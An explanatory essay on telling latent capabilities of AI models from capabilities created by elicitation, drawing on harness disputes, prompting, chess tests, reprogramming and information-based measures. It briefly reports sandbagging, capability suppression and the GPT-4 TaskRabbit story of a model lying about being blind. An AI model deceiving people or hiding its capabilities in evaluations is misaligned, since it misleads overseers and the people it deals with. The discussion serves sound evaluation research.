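# Telling Latent Capabilities from Capabilities Created by Elicitation in AI Models

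## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Elicitation, in the study of AI models, means any method that gets a model to show its best performance on a task. The method may be a better prompt, repeated attempts, access to tools, further training or a direct change to the model's internal activity. Models often fail a task when someone simply asks and pass it after one of these methods, and researchers then disagree about what the pass shows. The model may have had a latent capability, one that was there before elicitation but did not appear under ordinary prompting. Or the capability may be a created one, which exists only because the method supplied the needed information or skill. (A capability is what a model can do on a stated class of tasks, as distinct from what it does on one occasion.)

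A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell latent capabilities from those created by elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark made of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once that record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old play, the score on the public games, which measures how few moves a player needs relative to a human baseline, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier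 model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had already given reasons to distrust gains of this sort. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The paper concludes that an engineered harness measures the human intelligence that went into building it. The example is less clear-cut, because neither game is among the three that the paper lists as targets, so the 97.1% must reflect some transfer. Still, the paper's worry is fair. Could GPT-5.6 Sol play that six-level game all along, or did the new settings make it able to?

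### How a language model answers, and what elicitation changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

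P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next. Sampling also makes it close to useless to ask whether a model could ever produce an answer. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a model gives many token sequences a nonzero probability, so the useful question is whether an answer appears within a finite budget of samples and computation.

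A model computes its probabilities using weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from its weights for a particular text. Elicitation can change the weights or activations directly, or it can change only the input or the number of answers the model generates.

Prompting changes the model's input by rewording the request, adding instructions or including worked examples. A harness also works largely through the input. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it, a harness controls what the model sees (the instructions, tool descriptions and history), how its actions are executed and when the episode ends. A tool such as a code interpreter does part of the task itself and returns the result as more input.

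Repeated sampling changes only the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though someone must still pick it out. Researchers report such results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small or specialised set of examples. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, using rewards for the model's answers as the training signal. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt.

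Testers usually combine several elicitation methods. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, tools and multi-agent set-ups. Under that policy, testers should scale their effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

### Revealed and learned capabilities

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open research problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) ask how to distinguish "revealed" capabilities, which are inherent in a model, from "learned" capabilities, which a model exhibits because someone has highly optimised the elicitation. Later literature keeps returning to this form of the question. In the survey's example, a model that can add but cannot multiply is given a prompt that exhaustively explains and demonstrates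 how to multiply using additions. The model can then multiply, although its weights have not changed. The algorithm came from the prompt, so anyone who credits the model with a prior ability to multiply has overestimated it.

The example also shows why a capability cannot be classed as latent or created solely by the method used to elicit it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is convenient for experimenters, but it would class the multiplication as latent. It could also misclassify capabilities that appear after training. On Li and Liu's account, fine-tuning may only raise the probability of answers that were already within practical reach, in which case the capability is not new even though the weights have changed.

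The answer matters for safety evaluation because a developer may justify releasing a model by citing tests in which it failed to do something dangerous. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) observes that tests which vary only the input give a lower bound on capability. How far the true level may lie above that bound, and who could reach it, depend on whether the missing capability is latent. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) pose the question as whether a capability is elicited or taught. Eliciting a latent capability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it, whereas having to teach a model the capability is a higher and more predictable barrier. As they also note, both cases can start from an identical score at first test,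 so a developer cannot tell from a failed test alone which one applies.

In science, the problem is knowing what a published score describes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that does not state the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that one model's best result is 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and summarises long play. The foundation now publishes both scores. It treats the first as a measure of how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the second as a measure of how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it. Both scores are correct, but they would give readers different ideas of what the model can do if reported alone.

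### Four explanations of a late success

Suppose a model fails a test, then passes it after someone applies a method. The ability may have been withheld. Anwar and colleagues note that safety training often works by suppressing capabilities, so an ability can seem absent on a benchmark when training has only kept it out of the model's answers. A model might also underperform on purpose in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

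A less dramatic possibility is that the model had the ability but the test did not elicit it. The prompt may have been unclear, or the test may have withheld something the model needed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, built a controlled case. A low-cost OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was shown a fact early in an episode and later had to choose the matching option out of ten. With its full history, it succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns and the model could not look the fact up again, it succeeded in 15, about what guessing would give. When it could look the fact up, it did so and succeeded in all 200, so it had been able to apply the fact throughout.

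Something similar may explain much of the ARC-AGI-3 gap. Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, first with the standard harness, which drops old turns, and then with a version in which the model summarized them instead. The mean score rose from 9 to 63 out of 100. Each mean comes from one counted run per game, and he chose games with a large published gap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

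The method may instead have created the ability, as in the multiplication example. Checking for this means examining what the method contains. A tutorial, a set of solved problems or a strategy written into a harness can give the model a skill that came from the people who wrote it. A setting that only returns the model's own earlier reasoning contains no such material, though it lets the model build on that reasoning.

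Finally, the success may be an artefact, meaning that it shows no capability at all. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the clearest example, a harness that the ARC Prize Foundation released to make this point. It scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Leaked answers are harder to spot. Anwar and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's pass rate on online programming and mathematics problems rose with a problem's popularity if the problem predated the model's training cut-off, but was not correlated with popularity for later problems. Chance and selection can also produce false successes on a smaller scale. Two of Lencevicius's runs of one game, with the same model and harness, scored 58 and 18. An experimenter who happened to score 18 before a change of method and 58 after it would report an uplift (a rise in score after elicitation) of 40 points, even if the new method did nothing.

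A rise in score can have more than one of these causes. If a prompt both clears up a misunderstanding and teaches the model a step, the useful question is how much each contributed to the rise.

### When a result counts as evidence

All four explanations predict that the model will pass after elicitation, which is why the pass alone decides so little. The general principle is the law of likelihood. As *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia entry, states it, a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if the evidence is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Bayes' rule says what to do with that ratio. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ and a result e, the odds form, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write it, is:

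P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂))

The left side is the odds after seeing the result. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 1, the result does not change the odds, however striking it looks. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* extends the rule to several rival explanations by multiplying the prior odds of each by the probability of the result under that explanation.

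As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model fails at multiplication. Assume for simplicity that only one of the four explanations is true, and that all four are equally likely at the start. In the first test, the model passes after the long tutorial. In the second, a fresh copy of the model passes after a one-line prompt that contains no part of the algorithm.

| Explanation | Probability of the first result | Probability of the second, given the first | Share of belief after both |
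|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Present but not called on | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Created by the tutorial | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Artefact | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1% |

Passing after the tutorial does not distinguish an ability that was already present from one the tutorial created, because the probability of passing is 0.8 in either case. Passing with the one-line prompt favours prior presence by 25 to 1. Although the prompt is a weaker elicitation method, it is a better test because an ability created by the tutorial would be unlikely to appear without the tutorial.

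The same reasoning applies to the ARC-AGI-3 results. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, so the rise to 38.3% is much more likely if GPT-5.6 Sol already had the skill to work out such games and the old harness kept erasing its progress than if the settings supplied that skill. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% is weaker evidence of existing skill, because a harness with a built-in strategy could produce that score either by organising a skill the model had or by providing one it lacked.

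Every test of prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, steering or withheld ability has to meet this standard. Experimenters can estimate one of the probabilities, rather than guess it, by applying the same elicitation to a control model, a comparable model known to lack the capability. If the control improves as much as the model under test, the improvement is not evidence that the tested model already had the capability.

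## The view that one success proves the capability was there

One view is that a single success proves the model already had the capability. If a model fails a problem but solves it after someone rewords the prompt without giving away the solution, the solution must have come from the model, and it failed earlier only because the prompts were poor.

This view took shape in mid-2020 among the first outside users of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that they controlled almost entirely by rewriting its prompt. Gwern Branwen, a writer who tested the model at length, summarized the view as "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) records this slogan and Branwen's reason for it, which was that nearly every time GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Branwen eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti's blog post *GPT-3*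 (2020) likewise argues that a failure proves that the prompt did not work, but not that the model cannot do the task.

### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

One success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, because the claim is only that at least one workable prompt exists. Proving that the model cannot do the task would require trying every prompt and every setting, which is impossible.

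Sampling settings alone can hide an ability. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at a temperature of zero the model always produces its most probable token. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that a model at temperature zero can return the same wrong answer every time, even if it would almost always be right when someone sampled at a higher temperature and ranked the results. Repeated failures at temperature zero are then no more informative than a single failure.

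A success proves only that some prompt produces the right answer. Showing that the model already had the capability also requires ruling out that the prompt supplied it, as the multiplication tutorial did in Anwar and colleagues' example.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that solved examples in a prompt improve GPT-3's performance mainly by helping it locate a task it had already learned in training. A common interpretation was that the model learned the task from the examples. They tested their argument on French-to-English translation and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, with a maximum of 100. When they reproduced OpenAI's original prompt without examples, a version of GPT-3 called Curie scored 18.7. Adding ten examples raised the score to 27.9. Curie scored 33.3 with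 no examples when the prompt contained only the label "French:", the French sentence, and the label "English:".

Two labels contain no French vocabulary or grammar, so they cannot have taught Curie to translate. Adding one solved example to the labels lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. This is thin evidence for the argument, since it comes from one language pair. On a smaller model, the labels scored slightly below ten examples (23.5 against 25.1), although another prompt without examples scored higher than the ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples, so examples may do more than point the model to a task it already knows, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test.

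Translation is also a favourable case for the argument because a short prompt can't contain a whole language, though it can contain a method for multiplying.

### Step-by-step prompting

In the best-known case from this period, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before each answer and gave no solved examples. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The sentence also helped with tasks as different as tracking coin flips and working out dates. Kojima and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models hold a lot of hidden "zero-shot knowledge", meaning knowledge that a model can use without examples.

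The sentence works by changing what the model writes before its answer. A model that answers at once must compute the result before it produces the first token of the answer, whereas one that writes out its working can compute one step at a time, using each step as input for the next.

Of the four explanations for a late success, the results come close to ruling out that the prompt created the ability, because the sentence contains no arithmetic and is the same for every task. They also rule out chance, because the rise was large and covered many questions. Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because although the model saw the same questions in both conditions and a memorised answer could have helped in both, a memorised worked solution might come out only when the model writes its working. The comparison doesn't test whether the model was withholding the ability, though there is little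 reason to suspect it.

The remaining explanation is that the model already had, but was not using, the ability to solve many of these problems by writing out its working. The result does not show that it could solve them without doing so.

### Uneven chess

Chess has produced the most discussed case reports, partly because software can check every move and rate the player. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post about a 2023 version of ChatGPT, describes a "magic prompt" that told the model it was a grandmaster and supplied the full record of the game before every move. The post reports every game its author played with this model.

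| Prompt | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magic prompt | The author, playing a bizarre opening | ChatGPT gives checkmate on move 19 |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish, a chess program, at level 1 | ChatGPT gives checkmate on move 22 |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish at level 2 | ChatGPT far ahead, then an illegal move on move 33 |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish at level 3 | Even game, then an illegal move on move 20 |
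| Ordinary conversation | The author | No legal move by move 8 |
| Ordinary conversation | Stockfish at level 1 | No legal move by move 14 |

The author chose the bizarre opening to make sure that ChatGPT could not replay a game from its training data. The record of moves added no information, because the same moves were already in the conversation. The author also tried the prompt on Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, and neither could play legal chess with or without it. This informal check served as a control, showing that the prompt did not supply the rules of chess. The games cannot show which of the two ingredients mattered. The author guesses that it was the full record, which looks more like the chess games in a model's training data than a conversation does.

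A later OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played much better. *Debunking the Chessboard* puts it at about 1750 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, and reports that it made an illegal move in 16% of games. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against the chess program Stockfish. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), each model received the same query, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seriously challenged Stockfish. This was odd because newer and generally stronger OpenAI models did badly.

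A week later Dynomight had a partial explanation, which Simon Willison's blog summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024). The successful model was a completion model, which continues a text, while OpenAI's other models in the test were chat models, which receive the game as part of a conversation. Dynomight brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost up to the completion model's level, mainly by giving it three examples of a position and a legal reply and by having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing its own.

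Three examples cannot teach anyone to play chess well, and repeating the moves adds no new information, so most of the skill must have come from GPT-4o. Willison also notes in his summary that OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, only from players rated 1800 or higher, which makes it more likely still that the skill was already there. How the game is presented also matters after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that a chat model fine-tuned on chess played much better when it saw the game as one block of moves than as alternating messages.

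Dynomight's results don't show whether chat training left the skill intact but harder to reach, or damaged it so that prompting recovered only part of it. Dynomight also found the two changes by trying many prompts, which can inflate a score.

The chess games also show how easily a reader can overestimate what a success proves. Commenters on the forum post played gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct themselves. One judged its rating to be near 2000 in ordinary play, then chose an unconventional, closed opening and found it no better than the older models. In another game, the human marched the white king up the board. The model copied each king move and was in checkmate by move nine. Its good games were evidence of a capability, but that capability covered familiar kinds of position better than chess as a whole.

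### Two cases in which the method did the work

A win does not show where a model's skill came from. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions with the best moves supplied, and it reached an Elo rating of 1788 when it could sample ten times, about the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone who saw each model win once could not tell that Zhang and colleagues had trained theirs specifically for chess. The argument from one success therefore applies most naturally to prompts, because anyone can read what a prompt contains.

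Even a prompt can do the task for the model. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time, and 73% when given a list of the legal moves. Claude wrote this summary of the benchmark, which jonathan (2026) also posted in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them. If they are right, the list produced a large uplift without revealing any hidden chess skill, since a program that picked moves from it at random would make legal moves 100% of the time. The summary treats the rise as evidence that the model does not keep track of the board.

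### The lesson from ape-language research

Experimental psychologists have often seen impressive successes that turned out to mean little. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares current AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Observers took this as an invented compound word, but she could have been signing about the water and then about the bird. They had recorded the most striking combinations without counting the rest or estimating how often such combinations would arise by chance.

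Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but his trainer was similarly giving away the answer by breathing out at the right moment.

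Washoe's sign may have been an artefact of chance and selection. The trainers' cues are closer to a created capability, since the answer came from the people running the test. Summerfield and colleagues find both problems in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to block bots, and lied to the worker about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not. They also quote a paper on deception in a simulated trading firm, which calls its single example "an existence proof".

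Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that anecdotes are a reasonable way to measure capacity when the concern is worst-case behavior. They answer that without replication, nobody can tell a stable tendency from a random event. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, where one bad call doesn't show whether the player is a cheat or just made a mistake.

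This answer works well for claims about what a model tends to do, but only partly for claims about what it can do. A tendency is about how often a model does something, so establishing one takes more than one observation. A capability claim needs evidence that the success was not luck and was not supplied by someone else, which one observation can sometimes provide. Of their criticisms, the one about the TaskRabbit story weakens a capability claim most, because it shows that a person did part of the work.

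### When one success is strong evidence

A defender of the one-success view can reply that some tasks are almost impossible to pass by luck. Suppose a program draws two random six-digit numbers, and a model without tools returns their 12-digit product. Rough estimation might give the first three digits, and a simple rule the last two. A guess at the other seven would be right once in 10 million attempts. Even an experimenter who tried 1,000 prompts and reported only the one that worked would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fooled by a guess. The numbers are new, so the answer cannot have leaked. Further trials would measure how often the model succeeds, but the experimenter does not need them to rule out chance.

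The reply holds for this task because the probability of a lucky success is tiny and easy to calculate. Chess moves are much easier to get right by accident. The ChatGPT post claims that the game with the bizarre opening is "more than enough evidence" that the model knows the rules. Suppose a model that relied on familiar patterns instead made a legal move 90% of the time. That rate would fit the games without the special prompt, which broke down by moves 8 and 14. The model would then make 19 legal moves in a row in 14% of games (0.9¹⁹), so the game's legality alone is weak evidence, although the checkmate strengthens it. The four games with the special prompt contain 92 legal moves before the illegal ones, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 at the same rate. The full set of games therefore provides the evidence the author wanted from the single game, and it can do so because the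 author reported all of them.

So the first requirement is a task that a model without the capability would be very unlikely to solve, even across all the attempts the experimenter made. The model must also have no access to the answer. Newly generated problems prevent leaks from training data, and an experimenter who does not know the answer cannot hint at it in follow-up messages, the way Clever Hans's trainer gave cues to his horse.

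How the problem is chosen affects how far the conclusion extends. If the problem is drawn at random from a class, a pass on the first draw is 90 times as likely from a model that can solve 90% of the class as from one that can solve 1%, so it is strong evidence for the higher figure. If the experimenter instead picks a problem because it suits the model, a pass supports a claim only about problems like that one.

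The last requirement is that the method must not supply the capability itself. "Let's think step by step" meets it, because anyone can see that the sentence contains no arithmetic. A list of legal chess moves fails it. Longer prompts are harder to judge by reading, since a worked example or a piece of advice may supply the one step the model lacked. However difficult the task, a success with such a prompt needs a comparison like the one with Claude and Llama 2, which could not play chess before receiving the same help and still could not play afterward.

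## The view that the method can supply the capability

A language model needs an input to do anything, and someone has to choose that input. The plain prompt in a failed first test is as much a choice as the clever prompt in a later, successful one. One can therefore argue that a capability belongs to the combination of model, prompt, tools and training, never to the model alone, and that changing any part gives a new combination with different abilities. On this view, saying after a success that the ability "was in the model" is uninformative, because an experimenter with enough freedom could get almost any ability out of almost any network.

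That last claim sounds exaggerated, but research on extreme cases comes close to bearing it out.

### Giving an image classifier a new job

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection and made them count squares. They placed a small picture of white squares in the middle of a larger image and used the network's first ten labels to stand for the numbers one to ten, so that "ostrich" meant ten squares. They showed the network labelled examples, calculated how each pixel in the surrounding border should change to make the right label more probable, adjusted the border and repeated this up to 100,000 times. They kept the network's weights fixed and used the same finished border for every picture.

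With such a border, six networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. With other borders, they read handwritten digits not used in the search with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten new classes with 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy.

The network must be computing its answers from the border and the picture together. The border is the same for every picture, so it can't contain the answers, and it can't work just by pushing the network towards certain labels. Elsayed and colleagues point out that such a push is all a border could provide in a purely linear network, where it would add the same amount to a label's score whatever the picture showed. The result proves that changing only the input can make a fixed network perform a task that its training never included. It doesn't prove that the network could already read digits, since the labelled examples specified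 the task and the border had about 266,000 adjustable values.

Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the digits' pixels to remove any resemblance to photographs, and accuracy stayed at about 97%, so the result does not seem to depend on that resemblance. They also tried six untrained networks with random weights. Four reached only 10% to 19% on the digits, about what guessing would give or a little better, while one reached 45% and one 93%. A later paper, quoted in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), likewise reports that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. Training on photographs therefore seems to have contributed something, though Elsayed and colleagues caution that the random weights may be badly scaled. They could not tell whether no working border existed or it was too hard to find.

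### Abilities inside untrained networks

Other methods succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave an image network random weights and never changed them. They gave each weight a score and switched off all but the highest-scoring 30% in each layer. Training on labelled photographs adjusted the scores and so changed which weights stayed on. In a network of 69 million weights, the resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, the same as a smaller network trained in the usual way. The full network, trained normally, classified 78.1% correctly.

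They use a counting argument to explain why such subnetworks exist. Let q be the tiny probability that any one subnetwork has suitable weights, and S the number of subnetworks. The probability that none is suitable is roughly (1 − q)^S, which becomes negligible as the network gets wider because S grows so fast. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) also found subnetworks of a random network that can translate, with a BLEU score of 29.45 on one benchmark and 17.29 on a harder one.

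These results prove that a good classifier or translator existed among the random weights, but in much the way that a dictionary contains every poem written in its words. With every weight switched on, the image network's outputs are random, so its skill depends entirely on which weights are selected, and that selection came from labelled photographs. The role of selection is even clearer in *Slot Machines* (2021), which gives each connection two to eight fixed random values and uses training only to pick one of them. The resulting networks do about as well as conventionally trained ones. Here, "finding" an ability in the network is hardly different from training the network.

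In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) show that some abilities require much less training than others. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has an input layer that turns each symbol into numbers, inner layers that combine information across symbols, and an output layer that turns the result back into symbols. Zhong and Andreas left the inner layers random and trained only the input and output layers. The resulting transformers were 100% accurate at adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balanced. The trained layers handle one symbol at a time and cannot carry a digit from one column to the next, so the random layers must have done the carrying.

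Transformers with random inner layers did much worse at memorising arbitrary facts. When Zhong and Andreas tested memorisation of 262,144 random number pairings, fully trained transformers learned about 80% of them, while those with random inner layers learned under 5%. Given a suitable encoding, an untrained network can already perform the steps of addition, but it cannot already contain facts that someone made up at random. How informative it is to claim that a capability "was in the model" therefore depends on the task. The claim is worth very little for addition, because it is true even of untrained networks.

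### Prompts that work as programs

The same issue arises with prompts for language models. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. A function is computable if some Turing machine can compute it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following fixed rules.

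The proof constructs the transformer. The prompt describes the desired function as a list of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes, such as "move left", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell holds 0". The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes a record of each step, from which it can work out what is on the tapes. When it reaches the instruction to halt, it writes the answer. The transformer cannot have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

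This is an extreme case of the multiplication tutorial from Anwar and colleagues, since the prompt contains the whole method and the transformer contributes a general ability to follow instructions. If we credit the transformer with every skill that some prompt could produce, we should also credit a computer with no software installed with every skill that some program could give it. Qiu and colleagues also designed the transformer for their proof, so the proof does not show that any trained model would follow such prompts reliably, or that anyone could find the right prompt for a hard task.

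Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, extend the result to real models. They used an automated search to find a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 correctly applies all 1,857 rules of a simple system that can imitate any Turing machine. Untrained networks could do the same once the researchers had trained a codebook to translate the system's symbols into network inputs and the network's outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, but doesn't expand what the model can compute. They also argue that researchers should not blame published failures at planning or reasoning on inherent computational limits, because a suitable prompt must exist.

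This result gives a mathematical proof of the 2020 slogan that sampling can't prove absence, but it also shows why the slogan can't settle what a particular model can do. If a suitable prompt always exists, then every computable skill is latent in Llama 4, and equally in a large enough untrained network, so the slogan can't describe what training gave Llama 4. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the right prompt may be long and hard to find, and that limited computing power restricts what anyone can elicit in practice.

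### Comparing the information supplied with the information needed

These cases suggest comparing the information in the elicitation with the information the task needs. If the method supplies far less than the task requires, the model must have provided the rest. If it supplies as much or more, success shows little about the model.

Ramanujan and colleagues' selection does badly by this criterion. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits. The correct labels for all 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet take about 13 million bits, since each is one of 1,000 categories. The selection could therefore hold several times as much information as the labels contain.

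Choosing among prompts seems far less likely to supply the capability. Suppose an experimenter writes 50 prompts, tries each on a test of 100 questions with four options, and reports the best result. This choice has 50 possible outcomes, so it can convey at most log₂(50), or about 5.6, bits of information about the test. Specifying each correct answer takes 2 bits, or 200 bits for the whole test, so picking the best prompt cannot have supplied all the answers.

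Choosing the best of 50 prompts can still inflate the score a little. A theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) limits this effect. If each prompt has at most a probability β of giving a misleading score, the chosen prompt has at most a probability of 50β. A model that guesses every answer has about a 0.07% chance of getting 40 or more right with one prompt, so the best of 50 prompts would reach 40 less than 4% of the time. For a score of 35 or more, the chance is 1.6% with one prompt, and the limit for 50 prompts is 82%. A best score of 35 would therefore mean very little, while 50 would be strong evidence that the model was not just guessing.

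The 5.6 bits cover only the choice among prompts that the experimenter wrote without seeing the test. Someone who had seen it could put the answers into a prompt as a string of 100 letters. Rewriting the prompt after each result can also add information about the answers. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, so 50 rounds of rewriting could add more than 300 bits, which is more than the answers contain. Few experimenters would use nearly that much, but 5.6 bits is no longer an upper limit on the information their prompts could take from the test.

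The answers to one test are also different from the ability to do the task, which has to work on new questions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a measure for this purpose. For a task T and a target score δ, let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. Let C(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches it when it can also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

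I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The measure counts a prompt, a set of training examples and a change to the weights as parts of a program, which puts them on the same scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, programs as short as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, produced strong performance.

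The result depends on where one draws the line between the model and the method. Models that had only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text, typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After further training, much shorter programs achieved the same performance. Someone who counts the further training as part of the model will credit the model with far more than someone who counts it as elicitation. This is a reason to attribute the capability to the model and method together.

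### Where the criterion fails

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that their measure C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest possible program for a task, is uncomputable, so any program that an experimenter finds gives only an upper limit on it. The measure counts only the finished program and leaves out the search that found it.

A short hint can state a method that solves a whole task. Suppose the task is to say whether dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard with two squares removed. Each domino covers one black and one white square, so the answer is no if the missing squares have the same colour, and it is always yes if they differ. The answer key for a test of 1,000 such boards is about 1,000 bits. The hint "Compare the colours of the missing squares" takes fewer than 400 bits as ordinary text, which is too few to hold the answers, but the method it states works for every board.

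Comparing the hint's length with that of the shortest program, instead of the answer key, catches this case, because a program that compares two colours is also very short. But this works only because the trick is well known. For an unfamiliar kind of problem, an experimenter may not know whether a short method exists. The experimenter also can't tell from the hint's length whether the model already knew the colour argument and needed only a reminder. Picking one of 1,000 methods the model already knows takes about 10 bits, and explaining a new one need not take many more.

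Length can also mislead in the other direction, since a long prompt may contain nothing that helps with the task. Elsayed and colleagues found that much smaller borders still reprogrammed a classifier, though with lower accuracy, so reprogramming it did not require all 266,000 values. It is therefore better to look at what a method contains than at how long it is. Researchers who lock an ability behind a password follow the same principle when they choose a password that doesn't help with the task.

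Counting bits also doesn't show whether the model or the method does the computing. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that any procedure for turning a waterfall's movements into good chess moves would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, and would work as well without the waterfall. This is a reply to the old philosophical claim that a waterfall could count as playing chess if someone interpreted its movements as moves. An experimenter can check whether the method is doing the computing by replacing the model with something useless, such as a network with random weights. Ramanujan and colleagues' search still produced a good classifier from random weights, so the same search on a trained network would be poor evidence of what the network had learned in training. When Elsayed and colleagues used networks with random weights, their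 search for a border mostly failed to find one that worked well, which suggests that the trained networks were doing part of the computing.

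## Two conditional views: success if the model tried, and success at a given cost

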